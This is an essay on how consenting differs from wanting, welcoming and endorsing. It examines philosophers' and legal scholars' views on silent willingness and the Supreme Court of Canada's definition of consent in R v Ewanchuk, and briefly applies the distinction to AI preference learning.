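# Consenting versus wanting, welcoming and endorsing

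## What it is to consent, want, welcome and endorse

To consent to something is to permit it, while to want, welcome or endorse it is to have a favourable attitude towards it. The two usually go together. People mostly lend what they are happy to lend and accept invitations they are glad to have. But people also agree to things they would rather avoid and want things they have never agreed to. Judges and doctors regularly meet such cases, and philosophers and psychologists have studied them. These cases have recently begun to matter to people who build AI systems that act on a user's behalf.

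Ordinary speech does little to distinguish these notions. "Consent" has so many everyday uses that Bolinger (2019), in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, doubts whether they all refer to one thing. The narrower sense that matters in moral argument is easiest to see from what consent does.

### What consent does

On the standard view among philosophers, consent gives permission for something that the consenter would otherwise have a right against. A surgeon, for example, ordinarily owes each person a duty not to cut them open. When a patient consents to an operation, the surgeon no longer has that duty for that operation. The incision is just as deep and hurts as much afterwards, but the surgeon does not wrong the patient by making it. Rees and Ichikawa (2024) use a scalpel to illustrate this view in *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs*.

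Suppose a woman has a ladder in her garage. Because it is hers, her neighbour has a duty to leave it there. If she tells him to help himself, he may take it but doesn't have to, because her consent removes his duty without replacing it with another. *The Case for Consent Pluralism* (Keiser, 2022) contrasts consent, which creates a permission for the person who receives it, with a promise, which creates an obligation for the person who makes it.

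Consent is something the owner does. She exercises her authority over what is hers and releases another person from a duty, so that an act which would have wronged her no longer does. The neighbour now has permission to take the ladder, though he need not take it. Philosophers call the ability to make such changes a "normative power", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as an ability to alter one's own or other people's rights and duties by following some procedure. A passer-by who calls out "take the ladder" gives the neighbour no permission, even if he wants the gutters cleaned, because he has no authority over the ladder.

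Consent releases others only from duties they owe to the person who consents. If the neighbour has promised his wife to stay off ladders, the owner's consent doesn't release him from that promise. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, makes a similar point about a friend who lends a traveller a car to rush to the airport. The friend has waived the right that the traveller not take the car, but taking it may still be wrong if the trip is unimportant and the friend's family will struggle for days without it.

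Consent must also be valid, which means the person gives it without serious duress and with enough understanding of what they are agreeing to. Rees and Ichikawa compare invalid consent to counterfeit money, which is not a kind of money. In a case from Richard Pettigrew's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, a patient's family threatens to cut him off unless he signs the consent form. A surgeon who knows about the threat does wrong by starting to operate. Theorists disagree about whether consent happens in the mind or only once somebody has expressed it, but they mostly agree on its basic effect.

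### Two senses of "want"

Justin Gosling described a man who has worked all morning and badly wants to go out for some fresh air. Then a deeply depressed acquaintance who relies on his company sends him a note. The man goes to visit with a sinking heart and, when asked, says he did not want to go at all. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) imagines a reader objecting that the man must have wanted to make the visit more than he wanted to take his walk, since he was free to do either.

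Both of them seem to be right, and Heathwood concludes that "want" is ambiguous. In one sense, wanting something means finding it appealing, and in that sense the man wanted only the walk. In the other, it means being disposed to act to get it, and anyone who does something voluntarily wanted to do it in that sense. Heathwood borrows an argument for the ambiguity from Derek Parfit. Someone planning a day out with a friend might say, "I don't want us to do what I want us to do." The remark makes sense, which it could not if "want" had only one meaning.

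A closely related pair of terms is more useful for questions about consent. A person wants something *for its own sake* if they find it attractive apart from what it leads to. A person wants something *all things considered* if they prefer it to the available alternatives, even if it is unattractive in itself. Philosophy Now's *Desire 30 Years Later* gives the example of one person who wants to go for a walk for its own sake and another who wants to because walking will help them lose weight. A patient with an infected tooth wants a root canal all things considered but not for its own sake, because the drilling doesn't appeal to them but is better than losing the tooth.

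A person can want something both for its own sake and as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who desires his child's welfare for its own sake and also because he would sleep badly if the child were doing poorly. This distinction doesn't match Heathwood's exactly. A father may be thrilled at the thought of straight A's on his son's report card even though he wants them only as a means to something else, and Heathwood would count that as genuine attraction. The cases that cause trouble over consent are rarely this subtle, because the person usually finds the thing either plainly unattractive or plainly attractive but still off limits.

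### Welcoming and endorsing

To welcome another person's act is to receive it gladly, whether or not one wished for it beforehand. Suppose a woman comes home to find that a neighbour has let himself through her gate and mown the lawn. Nobody had asked her, and it had not crossed her mind that he might do it, so she had no wish for it. She is delighted, but later decides that people ought not to walk into other people's gardens, however kind their purpose. She welcomed what he did without having consented to it and without approving of it. Once the lawn is mown, she is pleased with it and in some sense wants it that way, but she had no want beforehand that the neighbour could have acted on.

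To endorse an act, or one's own desire for it, is to approve of it on reflection. A driver might believe, after some thought, that the police should stop cars at random to test for alcohol, and that they should make no exception for her. One night they stop her as she is hurrying to catch a train. She does not consent, since the police in her country don't need to ask, and she would much prefer to be on her way. She takes the test in a foul temper, but she still endorses the practice and its application to her.

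Philosophers writing about approval of one's own desires generally go back to Harry Frankfurt, who emphasised the human capacity to have desires about desires. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a person woken by a drunken reveller wants to yell at him but also wants not to act on that desire, and so does not endorse it. A strong favourable attitude can therefore lack the approval of the person who has it, which will matter later for proposals to treat endorsed desires as the next best thing to consent.

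### Consent without wanting, and wanting without consent

With "wanted" taken to mean wanted for its own sake, the combinations look like this.

| | Wanted | Not wanted |
|---|---|---|
| **Consented** | A haircut the customer has looked forward to all week | A dreaded root canal |
| **Did not consent** | A lift home that a guest hoped for but never accepted | A stranger's hand in one's coat pocket |

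Hardly anyone would say that the customer who asked for a haircut "consented" to it. Ichikawa (2020), in *Presupposition and Consent*, argues that using the word assumes that somebody else is asking. A friend who reads a draft as a favour consents to read it. Someone who runs a marathon to test their physical limits does not "consent" to run it, and it would be just as odd to say that they *failed* to consent. This seems right about the English word, and it is a reason for caution in describing sex that both people sought as merely "consensual". But the customer's request still changed what the barber was morally allowed to do. He had a duty not to cut her hair until she let him, and her asking released him from it just as well as agreeing to his suggestion would have.

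The lift home is a case of wanting without consent. The guest says she will walk, perhaps because she does not like to be a nuisance, but her host can see from her face that she would love to be driven. He may offer again. If he steers her into the car and locks the doors, he has taken her somewhere without her consent, even though she wanted the lift. People often decline what they want, for many reasons; Sex and Psychology's *Unwanted sex and nonconsensual sex are not the same thing* mentions someone who would like a night out with friends but has to work in the morning.

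So wanting something done does not amount to permitting it. Someone who knows that another person wants a thing done may still have a duty not to do it.

Bolinger gives a reason why it is good that the inference fails. If desire replaced consent, whether a surgeon wronged a patient would depend on whether the patient stably and autonomously desired the operation. Arnold might sincerely ask Beth, a surgeon, for an operation that is not strictly necessary but would probably improve his life. People are often poor judges of what they desire, and during the procedure Arnold may discover that he did not want it, all things considered. Beth would then have seriously wronged him and might owe him compensation. A conscientious surgeon might well decline for this reason, leaving Arnold without the operation. Consent lets Arnold accept the risk that he has misjudged his desires, so that Beth does not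 violate his rights even if he has.

Permission does not imply wanting either. A patient can give the dentist permission to drill without enjoying it. In a milder example from the legal scholar Robin West, reported in the blog post *West on sex law and consent* (2018), a person consents to see a film they have no wish to see because their partner or children would like to. Renzo describes an owner who doesn't care whether a friend uses her car. She says yes because it is a friendly thing to do, and the gesture has value even if the friend never uses the car.

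### Whether free consent always involves wanting

Someone may object that anyone who consents freely must, in *some* sense, want what they consent to. Nobody forced the patient to have the root canal. He weighed the options and chose it, so he must have wanted it in that sense.

This is true of the patient, in the sense of wanting all things considered. But granting it concedes little, because on Heathwood's account of the weaker, choice-based sense, wanting follows from voluntary action by definition. Saying that a person who agreed voluntarily "wanted" to agree, in that sense, adds no information. It is no reason to think that the thing appealed to them, which is what people commonly mean when they argue that someone who said yes must have wanted it.

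The reply also conflates wanting to consent with wanting the act consented to. Consenting is something the consenter does, while the act consented to is generally something another person does. If consenting is voluntary, it follows that the consenter wanted, all things considered, *to consent*, but not that they wanted the other person to go ahead. Bolinger mentions, in a footnote, a host who gives up his right to keep someone he dislikes away from his party, while still desiring that the person not attend. The host's first choice might be to invite the man and have him stay at home, his second to invite him and have him come, and his last to leave him out and face a quarrel with mutual friends. Given that ranking, inviting him is the sensible choice, and the host makes it freely. But he still prefers that the man stay away. If the man comes, he has permission, but his presence is unwanted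 in both senses. The objection therefore holds at most for wanting all things considered, and not always for that.

A person can want something all things considered without consenting to it. The Legal Theory Lexicon's *Consent* (2004), a guide for law students, separates wanting a kiss from choosing it, but allows that one might think the choice follows more or less automatically once the person wants the kiss all things considered. But suppose a man lives beside a playground, and balls come over his fence every afternoon. He would rather the children climbed over and fetched them than rang his bell each time or left the balls among his beans. Yet when they ask whether they may climb over, he says no, because he does not want to be responsible for a broken ankle. He can consistently prefer that they climb over and prefer not to permit it. If a child climbs over anyway, what the man wants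 on balance has happened without his consent.

Even theorists who think consent is purely a mental state can accept this. In *The Ontology of Consent*, Alexander (2014) identifies consent with waiving one's objection to an act in one's mind, which the man by the playground has not done. Bolinger points out that such theorists do not propose that merely desiring the act is consent.

### Why sex supplies so many of the cases

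Much of the writing on these questions concerns sex, partly because of the law. In a University of Oxford podcast (2026), West recalled that all fifty American states once defined rape as sex by force, against a woman's utmost resistance, with a woman other than the man's wife. Over time, the definition became sex without consent. Once consent determined whether sex was lawful or a grave crime, lawyers and philosophers had to say what consent was and whether a woman's desire had any bearing on it.

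The other reason is that the gap between consenting and wanting is more troubling in sex than elsewhere. The Philosophical Salon's *Consent is not a Contract* observes that most people do not want to have surgery, and nobody thinks worse of an operation for that. Few would take the same view of sex. Melbourne Law School's *Consensual but not mutually desirable* reports West as saying that most women and girls who have been heterosexually active have at some time consented to sex they did not want or welcome, for reasons that range from pleasing a boyfriend to keeping a place to live. Some of those reasons may cast doubt on whether the consent was valid. If it was valid, the partner did not violate the woman's rights, but the sex may still have harmed her.

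The same problem arises in preference learning, the practice of inferring what a person wants from their choices, ratings or words so that a machine can act on it. Choices are the most convenient evidence, but Heathwood notes that people can choose things that don't actually attract them, so a system that learns from choices may identify only what people want in the weaker sense. Better evidence might bring the system closer to what attracts people, but it would not give the machine permission to act, just as the host's correct reading of his guest's face did not entitle him to drive her home.

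## The willing person who says nothing

Suppose Dana keeps the manuscript of her first novel in a desk drawer. She badly wants her flatmate Paul to read it, but she is shy and has never said so or let it show. One afternoon, while she is out, Paul takes the manuscript from the drawer, knowing it is private, and reads it to the end. Dana is overjoyed when she finds out. Unlike the guest who hoped for a lift but said she would walk, Dana has given no refusal for Paul to respect. Did Paul wrong her, even though he did exactly what she hoped he would do?

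Paul behaved badly whatever the answer, since for all he knew she would be mortified. But people can behave badly without wronging anyone. If a man takes an umbrella he believes is a stranger's and then discovers it is his own, he has tried to steal and failed. Several legal philosophers would describe Paul similarly.

### The case that Paul did no wrong

Paul's duty to leave the drawer alone protects Dana from readers she does not want, but she wanted him to read what was in it. She would not have stopped him if she had been watching. It is hard to say what she could complain of on her own behalf, except that he risked reading it against her wishes.

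Hurd (2005), in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, reaches this kind of verdict in the harder setting of criminal law. Reviewing a book by the legal scholar Peter Westen, she considers a man who has intercourse with a woman who welcomes it but has done nothing to show it. He knows that she may be unwilling, so he is culpable. But she was gladly choosing the act, and Hurd thinks this defeats the claim that he raped her. He should be guilty at most of attempted reckless rape, because the law of attempts exists for culpable people who get lucky and in fact do no wrong. (Some lawyers think nobody can attempt a crime of recklessness, since an attempt requires intent. Hurd replies that a person can intend an action while knowing that the circumstances may make it criminal.)

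Hurd compares this with a real case from 1891, *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.*, in which a woman gave an outward sign of consent without choosing what followed. She joined a line of newly arrived immigrants and held out her arm, not realising that the doctor was about to vaccinate her. The doctor had every reason to think she agreed. Hurd would excuse him, but she holds that he violated the woman's rights. In her view, whether a person has been wronged depends on that person's state of mind, and outward signs affect only how much the other party is to blame. For this reason, she had warned in *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996) that a rule requiring outward expression might convict people of completed crimes when they were guilty, at most, of attempts.

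The philosopher Kent Hurtig gives a more general defence in *Consent and Normativity*, arguing that people's duties can change without their knowing it. A man whose best friend has secretly and unrepentantly betrayed him no longer owes that friend any special concern, though he still believes he does. A legislature can give citizens rights they have never heard of. Hurtig therefore sees nothing odd in someone having a permission they don't know about. In one of his examples, a host answers a friend's letter on Monday, saying that the friend is welcome to stay. The friend reads the answer on Wednesday, but the host surely consented on Monday. Hurtig also describes a research volunteer whose consent form goes missing before it reaches the researcher, and a paralysed patient who agrees to an operation but cannot tell the surgeon.

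The letter and the form show that consent need not reach the other person, but not that it can stay in the mind, since the host posted the letter and the volunteer filled in the form. Only the patient consents purely in thought, and a critic could deny that she has consented at all. More important for Dana's case, everyone in these examples has made up their mind. The host has decided to have his friend to stay and the patient has decided to have the operation, while Dana, as far as the story goes, has only wished.

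### Westen's three attitudes

Westen's account of the required state of mind is the broadest in this literature and the most likely to cover Dana. He calls this state of mind "factual consent", and as Hurd quotes him, any one of three attitudes is enough for it. The person may desire the act unconditionally. She may prefer it under the circumstances, all things considered. Or she may be so indifferent that she is willing to let others decide whether it occurs. Dana would qualify if she longed for Paul to read the novel, if she would rather he read it than kept asking what she was working on, or if she did not care and was content to let him decide.

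Westen does not think that factual consent gives permission by itself. In 1992 a man broke into a woman's apartment in Austin, Texas, and threatened her with a knife. She agreed to submit if he would wear a condom, and a grand jury declined to indict him for rape. Westen suggests in *Some Common Confusions About Consent in Rape Cases* that the jurors confused two meanings of "consent". The woman had consented factually, because she preferred this to the alternatives she believed she had, but not legally, because legal consent also requires the competence, knowledge and freedom that a jurisdiction considers sufficient. Hurd would not call this consent in any sense, since someone who submits at knifepoint gives her attacker no right to anything. Dana, however, was under no threat and knew her own manuscript, so on Westen's account her longing seems to be consent that gives permission.

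The account varies on whether consent requires a choice or only a desire. In the passage Hurd quotes, it is enough to *possess* a desire, but in his article Westen writes of a woman who *chooses* the act as what she desires or prefers, or as something she is content to leave to others. A person can have a desire without having chosen anything. If choice is essential, a desire is at most a reason for choosing. Hurd favors choice. In a passage from her earlier paper that Westen quotes, she equates consent "not to desire as such, but to the execution of a desire".

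When the act is somebody else's and the person says nothing, though, it is far from clear what executing the desire could consist in. Dana, for example, isn't the one who does the reading. Perhaps unexpectedly, the attitude closest to permission is leaving the matter to others. This is an attitude towards who decides, whereas desire and preference are attitudes towards the act. Someone who longs for Paul to read her novel may be quite unwilling to leave that decision to him.

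### Waiving an objection

Hurd's answer was that the consenter intends the other person's act. Alexander (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent (II)*, doubts that anyone can intend what somebody else does. He also points out that people who consent are often relieved when the other person does not act on it, which would be strange if they had intended the act. In his view, they intend only to forgo their moral objection to it.

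This is the source of Alexander's later view that to consent is to waive an objection in one's mind. Like Hurd's, it is a mental-state view, on which consent is complete before anyone has expressed it. Alexander treats the expression as evidence, which affects how culpable the other person is but does not create the consent. But his view differs sharply from the idea that wanting is enough. Manson (2016), who opposes mental-state views, stresses in *Permissive consent* that for Alexander consent is an act, not a condition that might happen to a person.

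Dana did not decide to want Paul to read her novel, and she could not stop wanting it by deciding to. But she can decide whether to keep her objection in force. She might decide that nobody may read any of it until she has fixed the ending, and still long for Paul to read it. On Alexander's view, Paul then wrongs her if he reads it. Or she might think one morning, "He can read it if he likes", and leave for work. Then she has waived her objection, and Paul is like the man with the umbrella. Her longing may be equally strong in both cases, and an observer would see no difference between them.

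Renzo brings out the same difference with two imaginary devices. The first detects people's desires without error, such as a friend's desire to lend you her car or someone's desire for you to kiss them. Renzo thinks this would be useful for making plans. You might put off asking anyone else for a car, or go and stand nearer the person who desires the kiss. But you would still have to wait, because either of them might decide not to authorise what they desire. The second device lights up only when a person waives their claim against the act. Renzo sees no clear reason why it would be wrong to go ahead once it has lit up, even if the person has not tried to tell you anything. Someone who thinks consent must be expressed will disagree about the second device, but has even more reason to accept what Renzo says about the first.

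Writers who hold that consent is a mental state do not always distinguish desire from waiver. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) agree that consent is an attitude, though they acknowledge that each of them describes it slightly differently. In one of their cases, a woman named Sue wants a man to have sex with her but physically resists him because she fears he will think less of her if she seems willing. He persists, and she is delighted. They conclude that he may have acted culpably but did not wrong her. Their description of the case covers what Sue wants and how she feels afterwards, but not whether she waives anything. Westen can count her desire as factual consent. Alexander's account requires a further fact about her, and her resistance is some reason to doubt that it holds.

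### Whether the decision has to show

Defenders of the communicative view hold that consent exists only once someone has expressed it to others, so they would say Dana has given none on either morning. Manson supports this view with the example of a woman who wants a suitor to kiss her hand and has mentally dropped any objection. When he asks, she notices a much wealthier suitor watching and says no, meaning to explain later. The first suitor kisses her hand anyway. Manson thinks the suitor wrongs her, and is not merely open to blame, because he has gone against an explicit refusal. Someone who holds the mental-state view, whom Manson calls a mentalist, can deny this, and Manson does not rest his case on the example.

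He relies instead on the way consent changes other people's reasons. If I tell you that the rain has stopped, I give you a reason to lower your umbrella only because you already had a reason to lower it once the rain stopped. A colonel's order gives the soldier a new reason, and it is meant to do so by getting the soldier to recognise that the colonel intends it to. Manson argues that consent works like the order, except that it removes a duty instead of imposing one. Someone who consents is therefore trying to get another person to recognise an intention, and to try, she must do something the other person could recognise. She need not succeed. Unlike Dana, an owner who leaves a note saying "Feel free to take the Bonneville for a spin" has consented to the loan of her motorcycle, even if nobody reads it. A friend who takes the motorcycle without having seen the note is blameworthy but does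 not wrong her.

Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, holds that consent always takes some public behaviour, and that it takes communication when the stakes are high. He tests his view on a couple who are each willing to have sex and intend to forgo any complaint, but who are too shy to say so and go ahead in silence. Alexander and his co-authors had argued that Dougherty must class each of them with someone who knowingly imposes sex on an unwilling partner, which seems harsh. He replies that impermissible acts can differ greatly in how bad they are, as stealing a pear and committing murder do. On his view, the couple's private willingness makes what they did much less wrong than sex against a person's will, though still impermissible, and the law could punish it less severely or not at all. Dougherty concedes that only the absence of willingness in the mind marks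 out the gravest sexual offences.

The same distinction between wrongs helps answer Hurd's claim that the lucky man is culpable but has wronged nobody. Keiser answers that it is wrong to run an unjustified risk of wronging someone, even if no one is wronged in the way risked, as when a person fires into a crowd and hits no one. Running the risk can also be a wrong *to* the person at risk, who may fairly hold the other to account. If Dana is delighted but still tells Paul that he should not have assumed she would not mind, she is making her own complaint, not one on behalf of morality in general. This shows that Paul may have wronged her even if her wish removed the original duty, but it does not show that the duty remained.

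Renzo tries to keep what is right on both sides. A parent watching a security camera sees an estranged son about to take money from the parent's car. The parent can't reach him in time and, not wanting him to become a thief, silently waives the claim to the money. Renzo thinks the son does not steal it, but calls the consent *defective* because the parent's will has adjusted to the son's behaviour when it should have guided it. In *full* consent, the other person responds to signs that the consenter has actually decided. Defective consent still removes the duty, but it leaves what Renzo calls a moral remainder, such as a reason to apologise, explain or make amends, even though the consenter can no longer claim any of these as a right.

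Hurd might attribute the remainder to the son's culpability. Renzo replies that the son might have needed the money to prevent some terrible harm, in which case he would not be culpable but would still seem to owe an explanation. The distinction gives a plausible result for Dana on the morning she thought "He can read it if he likes". Paul had her consent in a defective form, and he ought to tell her what he did. If she had only longed for him to read it, he would not have had even defective consent, because that still involves a decision.

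Criminal law cannot easily leave this question open, and Westen thinks legislatures may reasonably settle it in different ways. He imagines a man who agrees to help the police gather evidence against a violent partner. The man decides to go through with sex while pretending to be terrified, and the partner believes the terror is real. If consent is an attitude, as it is in Canada after *R v Ewanchuk* (1999), the partner is guilty only of an attempt. If consent is an expression, the partner is guilty of rape. Westen compares the first approach to the law of murder, which depends on whether a death occurs, and the second to the law of larceny, which punishes a thief's contempt for the owner whether or not the owner loses the property for good. *How to Think (Like a Lawyer) About Rape* (Ferzan and Westen, 2017) treats as central the question of whether the internal choice or the outward expression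 removes the harm of rape. Both sides of this disagreement are arguing about a choice, which the man in Westen's example made without any desire for the sex.

### The argument from control

The reason for insisting on a decision comes from what consent is for. Renzo suggests that if people have a moral power because it is valuable to them, we should expect the power to work in whatever way secures that value. What makes consent valuable, he thinks, is that it lets people shape their lives by controlling what others owe them. Put together with the difference between deciding and desiring, this gives an argument against treating desire as permission:

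1. The power to consent exists so that people can decide what others may do to them and to what is theirs.
2. A desire can arise without any decision.
3. What arises without a decision cannot do the work of deciding.
4. So a desire alone cannot do what consent does.

Someone might dispute the first step by saying that these duties exist to protect people from what they do not want. The duty to leave Dana's manuscript alone would then have no purpose once she wanted Paul to read it. Keiser adopts a similar view as a simplified working definition, on which a person consents in her mind to whatever she does not oppose, but adds that a serious theory might allow people to prefer things they do not consent to.

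But if desire counted as permission, her power to decide would also lose its point when she wanted Paul to read it and told him not to. He could answer her refusal by proving that she longed for him to go ahead. People are entitled to refuse what they want, and Manson notes that they may also consent on a whim, for selfish reasons or against their own interests. This makes sense if consent is a power to decide, but it is hard to explain if the only aim is to give people what they want. Renzo accepts that consent also serves people's interest in getting others to behave in certain ways. The argument can allow for this, because it requires only that control be one of the purposes of consent and that treating desire as permission would defeat that purpose.

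The second step is plainly true of longings like Dana's, and even more clearly true of desires that a person does not approve of, such as a woman's desire for a married man in Haslanger's (2008) example. It is less obvious for preferences that someone has reached by reasoning. Dana might think it over for a week and conclude that, on balance, it would be best if Paul read the book. She would then be like the man beside the playground, who had a settled preference and was still free to refuse.

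Keiser suggests a subtler worry, that a mental state may express a person's agency simply by responding to her reasons, even if it is not an action. Desires often respond to reasons. Dana's, for example, would fade if she learned that Paul mocked other people's writing. But beliefs respond to reasons too, and nobody can believe something just by choosing to. So Dana's desire can respond to her reasons without being under her control.

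The argument so far does not exclude silent consent. The mentalist can fairly reply that a choice Dana keeps to herself is still a choice. Renzo even uses the value of control to defend the mental-state view. If consent required the other person to understand the message, a distracted listener or a spam filter could deprive a person of control over whether she consents. In his example of the son and the money, only a silent waiver gives the parent any control.

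Dougherty thinks that control favours the other side. In his example, Harriet leaves her scarf at a party and silently decides that it is not worth collecting. Later she thinks she is being lazy and writes to ask for it back. If her silent decision had been enough to abandon the scarf, it would no longer be hers to claim. Dougherty concludes that people have more control when a decision does not bind them until they have expressed it. The example is less convincing for consent than for abandonment, because abandonment is final and consent can usually be withdrawn. A mentalist can say that Dana may silently withdraw the consent she silently gave. But Paul's duties would then change with thoughts he has no way of following, and Renzo grants that Paul has a strong interest in knowing what his duties are. Considerations of control don't clearly settle whether consent can be silent. They do count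 against treating mere desire as consent, because Dana would then have no say in what she permits, and Paul would not be told.

The argument shows that desiring is not consenting, but it leaves open whether Dana's desire made Paul's act permissible in some other way, as the need to get a sick child to hospital can make it permissible to take a car without asking. If she had decided that nobody was to read the book yet, it cannot have done so, because her decision would then count for nothing whenever she wanted the opposite. The case is harder if she had never considered whether to let him. Even then, the decision was hers, and Paul made it for her by opening the drawer. The fact that he chose what she would have liked is a good reason for her to forgive him, but not a reason to think she had already said yes in her own mind.

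### Wishing for something one has not agreed to

A second argument does not depend on any view about what consent is for. Suppose Iris is about to turn forty. She would love to come home and find that her friends have let themselves in, with the key she gave them for emergencies, and thrown her a party. She wants them to do this without her permission, because she would enjoy it partly for having been their own idea. She has told nobody about this wish. Such wishes are ordinary, and friends sometimes fulfil them.

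Iris wants her friends to let themselves in and throw the party, and she wants not to have consented to this. If wanting it were the same as consenting to it, she would have consented just by having the wish, and the second half of the wish could not come true while she held it. "I want a party I have not consented to" would mean "I want a party I do not want". The first sentence makes sense, so wanting cannot be the same as consenting.

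Wanting would still differ from consenting if Iris did not want P at all, but only the whole package, a party without her approval. A critic may say that this is what she wants, since she might hate a party that she had approved in advance. But if wanting were consenting, she would consent to the package by wanting it, and she has not consented to it.

A better objection is that many people who hope for a surprise party only want not to know about it beforehand. Someone who tells her friends in March that they are welcome to surprise her in June has consented, and the party can still be a surprise, so a surprise party is not necessarily held without consent. The argument needs someone like Iris, who wants the party to happen without her permission as well as without warning, but one such person is enough to show that the two attitudes are different.

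The example doesn't show that the friends do Iris a serious wrong. Hardly anyone would say they do, and Dougherty's point about degrees clearly applies here. Nor does the example count against Alexander's view, since Iris can wish for the party without waiving anything. It does bear on a remark by the philosopher Victor Tadros, whom Renzo quotes. Tadros thinks it incoherent to claim to consent to someone's act while intending to keep the consent secret from them, though one can certainly desire the act in secret. Renzo replies that this does not prove that consent requires outward action. Even so, it makes sense for Iris to keep her wish secret, whereas it would be odd to want to keep a permission secret.

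Israel (2024), in *Do You Mind Violating My Will?*, discusses a more troubling version of the same wish, in which people fantasize about a trusted partner overriding their decision to refuse sex. On Israel's analysis, they desire the frustration of their own decision, not any particular act. He compares them to a man who goes to meat festivals to train himself out of temptation and asks a friend to stop him whenever he is about to eat. In each case the person wants someone to thwart a choice that they will sincerely make. If wanting were consenting, a partner who guessed the fantasy could act on it straight away, and the person's refusal would not protect them.

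Israel does not accept that. He argues that the partners need a way to agree beforehand on a setting where the usual rules change. The permission then comes from that earlier decision, and the wish only explains why someone would make it. Iris could do something similar by telling her friends that she would love a surprise party one of these years. They would then have her permission to use the key, though she would lose the pleasure of having them think of it unprompted.

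## R v Ewanchuk: a court that defined consent as wanting

In *R. v. Ewanchuk* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada defined consent as wanting. Its judges still cite that definition, although Canada's Criminal Code defines consent as "voluntary agreement". If wanting something is different from deciding to allow it, the definition should eventually cause the court problems.

### The case

In June 1994 Steve Ewanchuk interviewed a young woman in Edmonton for a job at the stalls where he displayed his woodwork. They talked in his van and then in the trailer behind it, where he shut the door in a way that made her think he had locked it. He made a series of sexual advances. Each time she said no or asked him to stop, he stopped, and soon afterwards he went further. She was frightened but tried to look relaxed, because she thought that showing fear might make him violent.

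Ewanchuk did not testify. The trial judge believed the woman and found that in her mind she had not consented to any of the sexual touching, but he acquitted Ewanchuk. He reasoned that an observer could have taken her behaviour for agreement, and he called this "implied consent". Alberta's Court of Appeal upheld the acquittal by two to one.

The Supreme Court reversed the acquittal. Justice Major, writing for six of the nine judges, held that Canadian law has no defence of implied consent to sexual assault. The complainant either consented or did not, and once the trial judge had accepted that she did not, her outward calm could not raise a doubt about it. The Court entered a conviction rather than ordering a new trial.

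### One word with two meanings

Sexual assault has an act element (*actus reus*) and a fault element (*mens rea*). The prosecution must prove that the accused touched someone sexually without their consent, and that he knew they were not consenting, was reckless about it, or deliberately avoided finding out. Consent is part of both elements, and Justice Major gave it a different meaning in each.

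For the act element, a complainant consents if she "in her mind wanted the sexual touching to take place". Only her state of mind at the time matters, so she need not have said anything, and what the accused thought is irrelevant. For the fault element, consent means that she had "affirmatively communicated by words or conduct her agreement". An accused person who was wrong about her state of mind therefore has a defence only if he honestly believed that she had communicated agreement. In the philosophers' dispute over silent willingness, the Court takes the mental-state view for the act element and the communicative view for the fault element.

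Ewanchuk's lawyers emphasized that he had stopped whenever the complainant said no. The Court took this as proof that he had understood her. He knew on four occasions that she was not consenting, and nothing happened in between that he could honestly have taken for a change of mind.

### Why a guess about desire is no defence

Suppose a man touches a woman who has done nothing to invite it, because he sincerely believes she would like him to. Justice Major held that this belief, which he called "speculation as to what was going on in the complainant's mind", is no defence.

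A mistake of fact usually excuses a person if the act would have been innocent had the facts been as he supposed. Someone who takes another guest's coat, thinking it is his own, is not a thief. Under the Court's definition of consent for the act element, touching a woman who wants to be touched is not an offence, so the usual reasoning would acquit a man who mistakenly believes that she wants it. The Court reaches the opposite result by giving "consent" a different meaning for the fault element. The man must believe that she communicated her agreement, and he does not believe that. If he thinks silence is enough, he has made a mistake about the law, which is no excuse.

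There are good reasons for treating the accused this way. He could have asked, and if he guesses wrong, the complainant suffers an assault. A looser rule had also caused problems in Canada. Vandervort's *Affirmative Sexual Consent in Canadian Law, Jurisprudence, and Legal Theory* describes how men accused of sexual assault in the 1980s often claimed both that the complainant had consented and that, even if she hadn't, they had believed she had. Many cases never came to trial because police and prosecutors thought that even a less than honest belief might produce an acquittal. In 1986, Vandervort proposed that the law define consent as expressed voluntary agreement, so that an accused who relied on some other idea of consent would be mistaken about the law.

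Parliament put "voluntary agreement" into the Code in 1992. The Criminal Law Notebook's *Consent in Sexual Offences* explains that since 2018 the Code has also denied the defence of mistaken belief where there is no evidence that the complainant expressed her agreement in words or actively by conduct. The Alberta Court of Appeal's *R v Barton* (2024) confirms that a mistake about what legally counts as consent is not a defence.

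The rule would be needed even if the act element depended on whether she had silently *agreed* rather than on whether she "wanted" the touching. A man who merely guessed that she had agreed would still have no defence, because the rule concerns how a person may find out about someone else's mind, whichever state of mind matters.

### Putting the four combinations through the ruling

Leaving aside fear, fraud and abuse of authority, the Court's two meanings give these results if one takes the word "wanted" literally.

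| | Agreed, and said so | Did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanted it** | No offence | No offence, because the act element is missing |
| **Did not want it** | The act element is present, but the accused is not guilty because he believed she had agreed | An offence, unless the accused honestly believed she had said yes |

Nobody would quarrel with the results where wanting and agreeing go together. The trouble is in the other two boxes.

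A woman may want a man and still turn him down, perhaps because she is married or he is her boss. If consent means wanting, he could touch her anyway and answer the charge by showing that she had wanted him. The Code prevents this where she has refused, because it provides that there is no consent when the complainant expresses a lack of agreement by words or conduct. But if he touches her after she has decided against it and before she has said so, she consented on the Court's wording but not on the Code's, because she had not agreed to anything, even in her own mind.

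Defining consent as wanting also fails in the opposite direction, when someone agrees freely but reluctantly. Imagine a woman who is tired and tells her husband that they can have sex if he likes, half hoping that he will fall asleep. He has not pressured her, and she knows that she could say no without any unpleasantness, but she does not want sex. Taken literally, the Court's definition implies that she has not consented and that the act element of sexual assault is present. Her husband escapes conviction because he believed that she had said yes. Yet the defence he relies on is honest but mistaken belief, and he was right that she had said yes.

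The problem extends beyond sex, since sexual assault in Canada is a form of assault. Justice Major wrote of assault generally that "any intentional but unwanted touching is criminal". But if a man who is terrified of needles lets a nurse vaccinate him and hates every second of it, the nurse has not assaulted him.

One could rescue the definition in the nurse's case by taking "wanted" to mean wanted all things considered, since the man prefers the injection to the disease. But this does not help with the tired wife. She would most like to say yes and then be left in peace, much like the host who invites a man in the hope that he will stay at home. She prefers agreeing to refusing, but she would prefer that her husband not act on her agreement.

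Defining consent as "voluntary agreement" gives the right answer in all these cases. The wife and the man with the needle phobia both agreed voluntarily, while the woman who wanted a man but decided against him did not agree. The definition also avoids the question of which sense of "want" applies.

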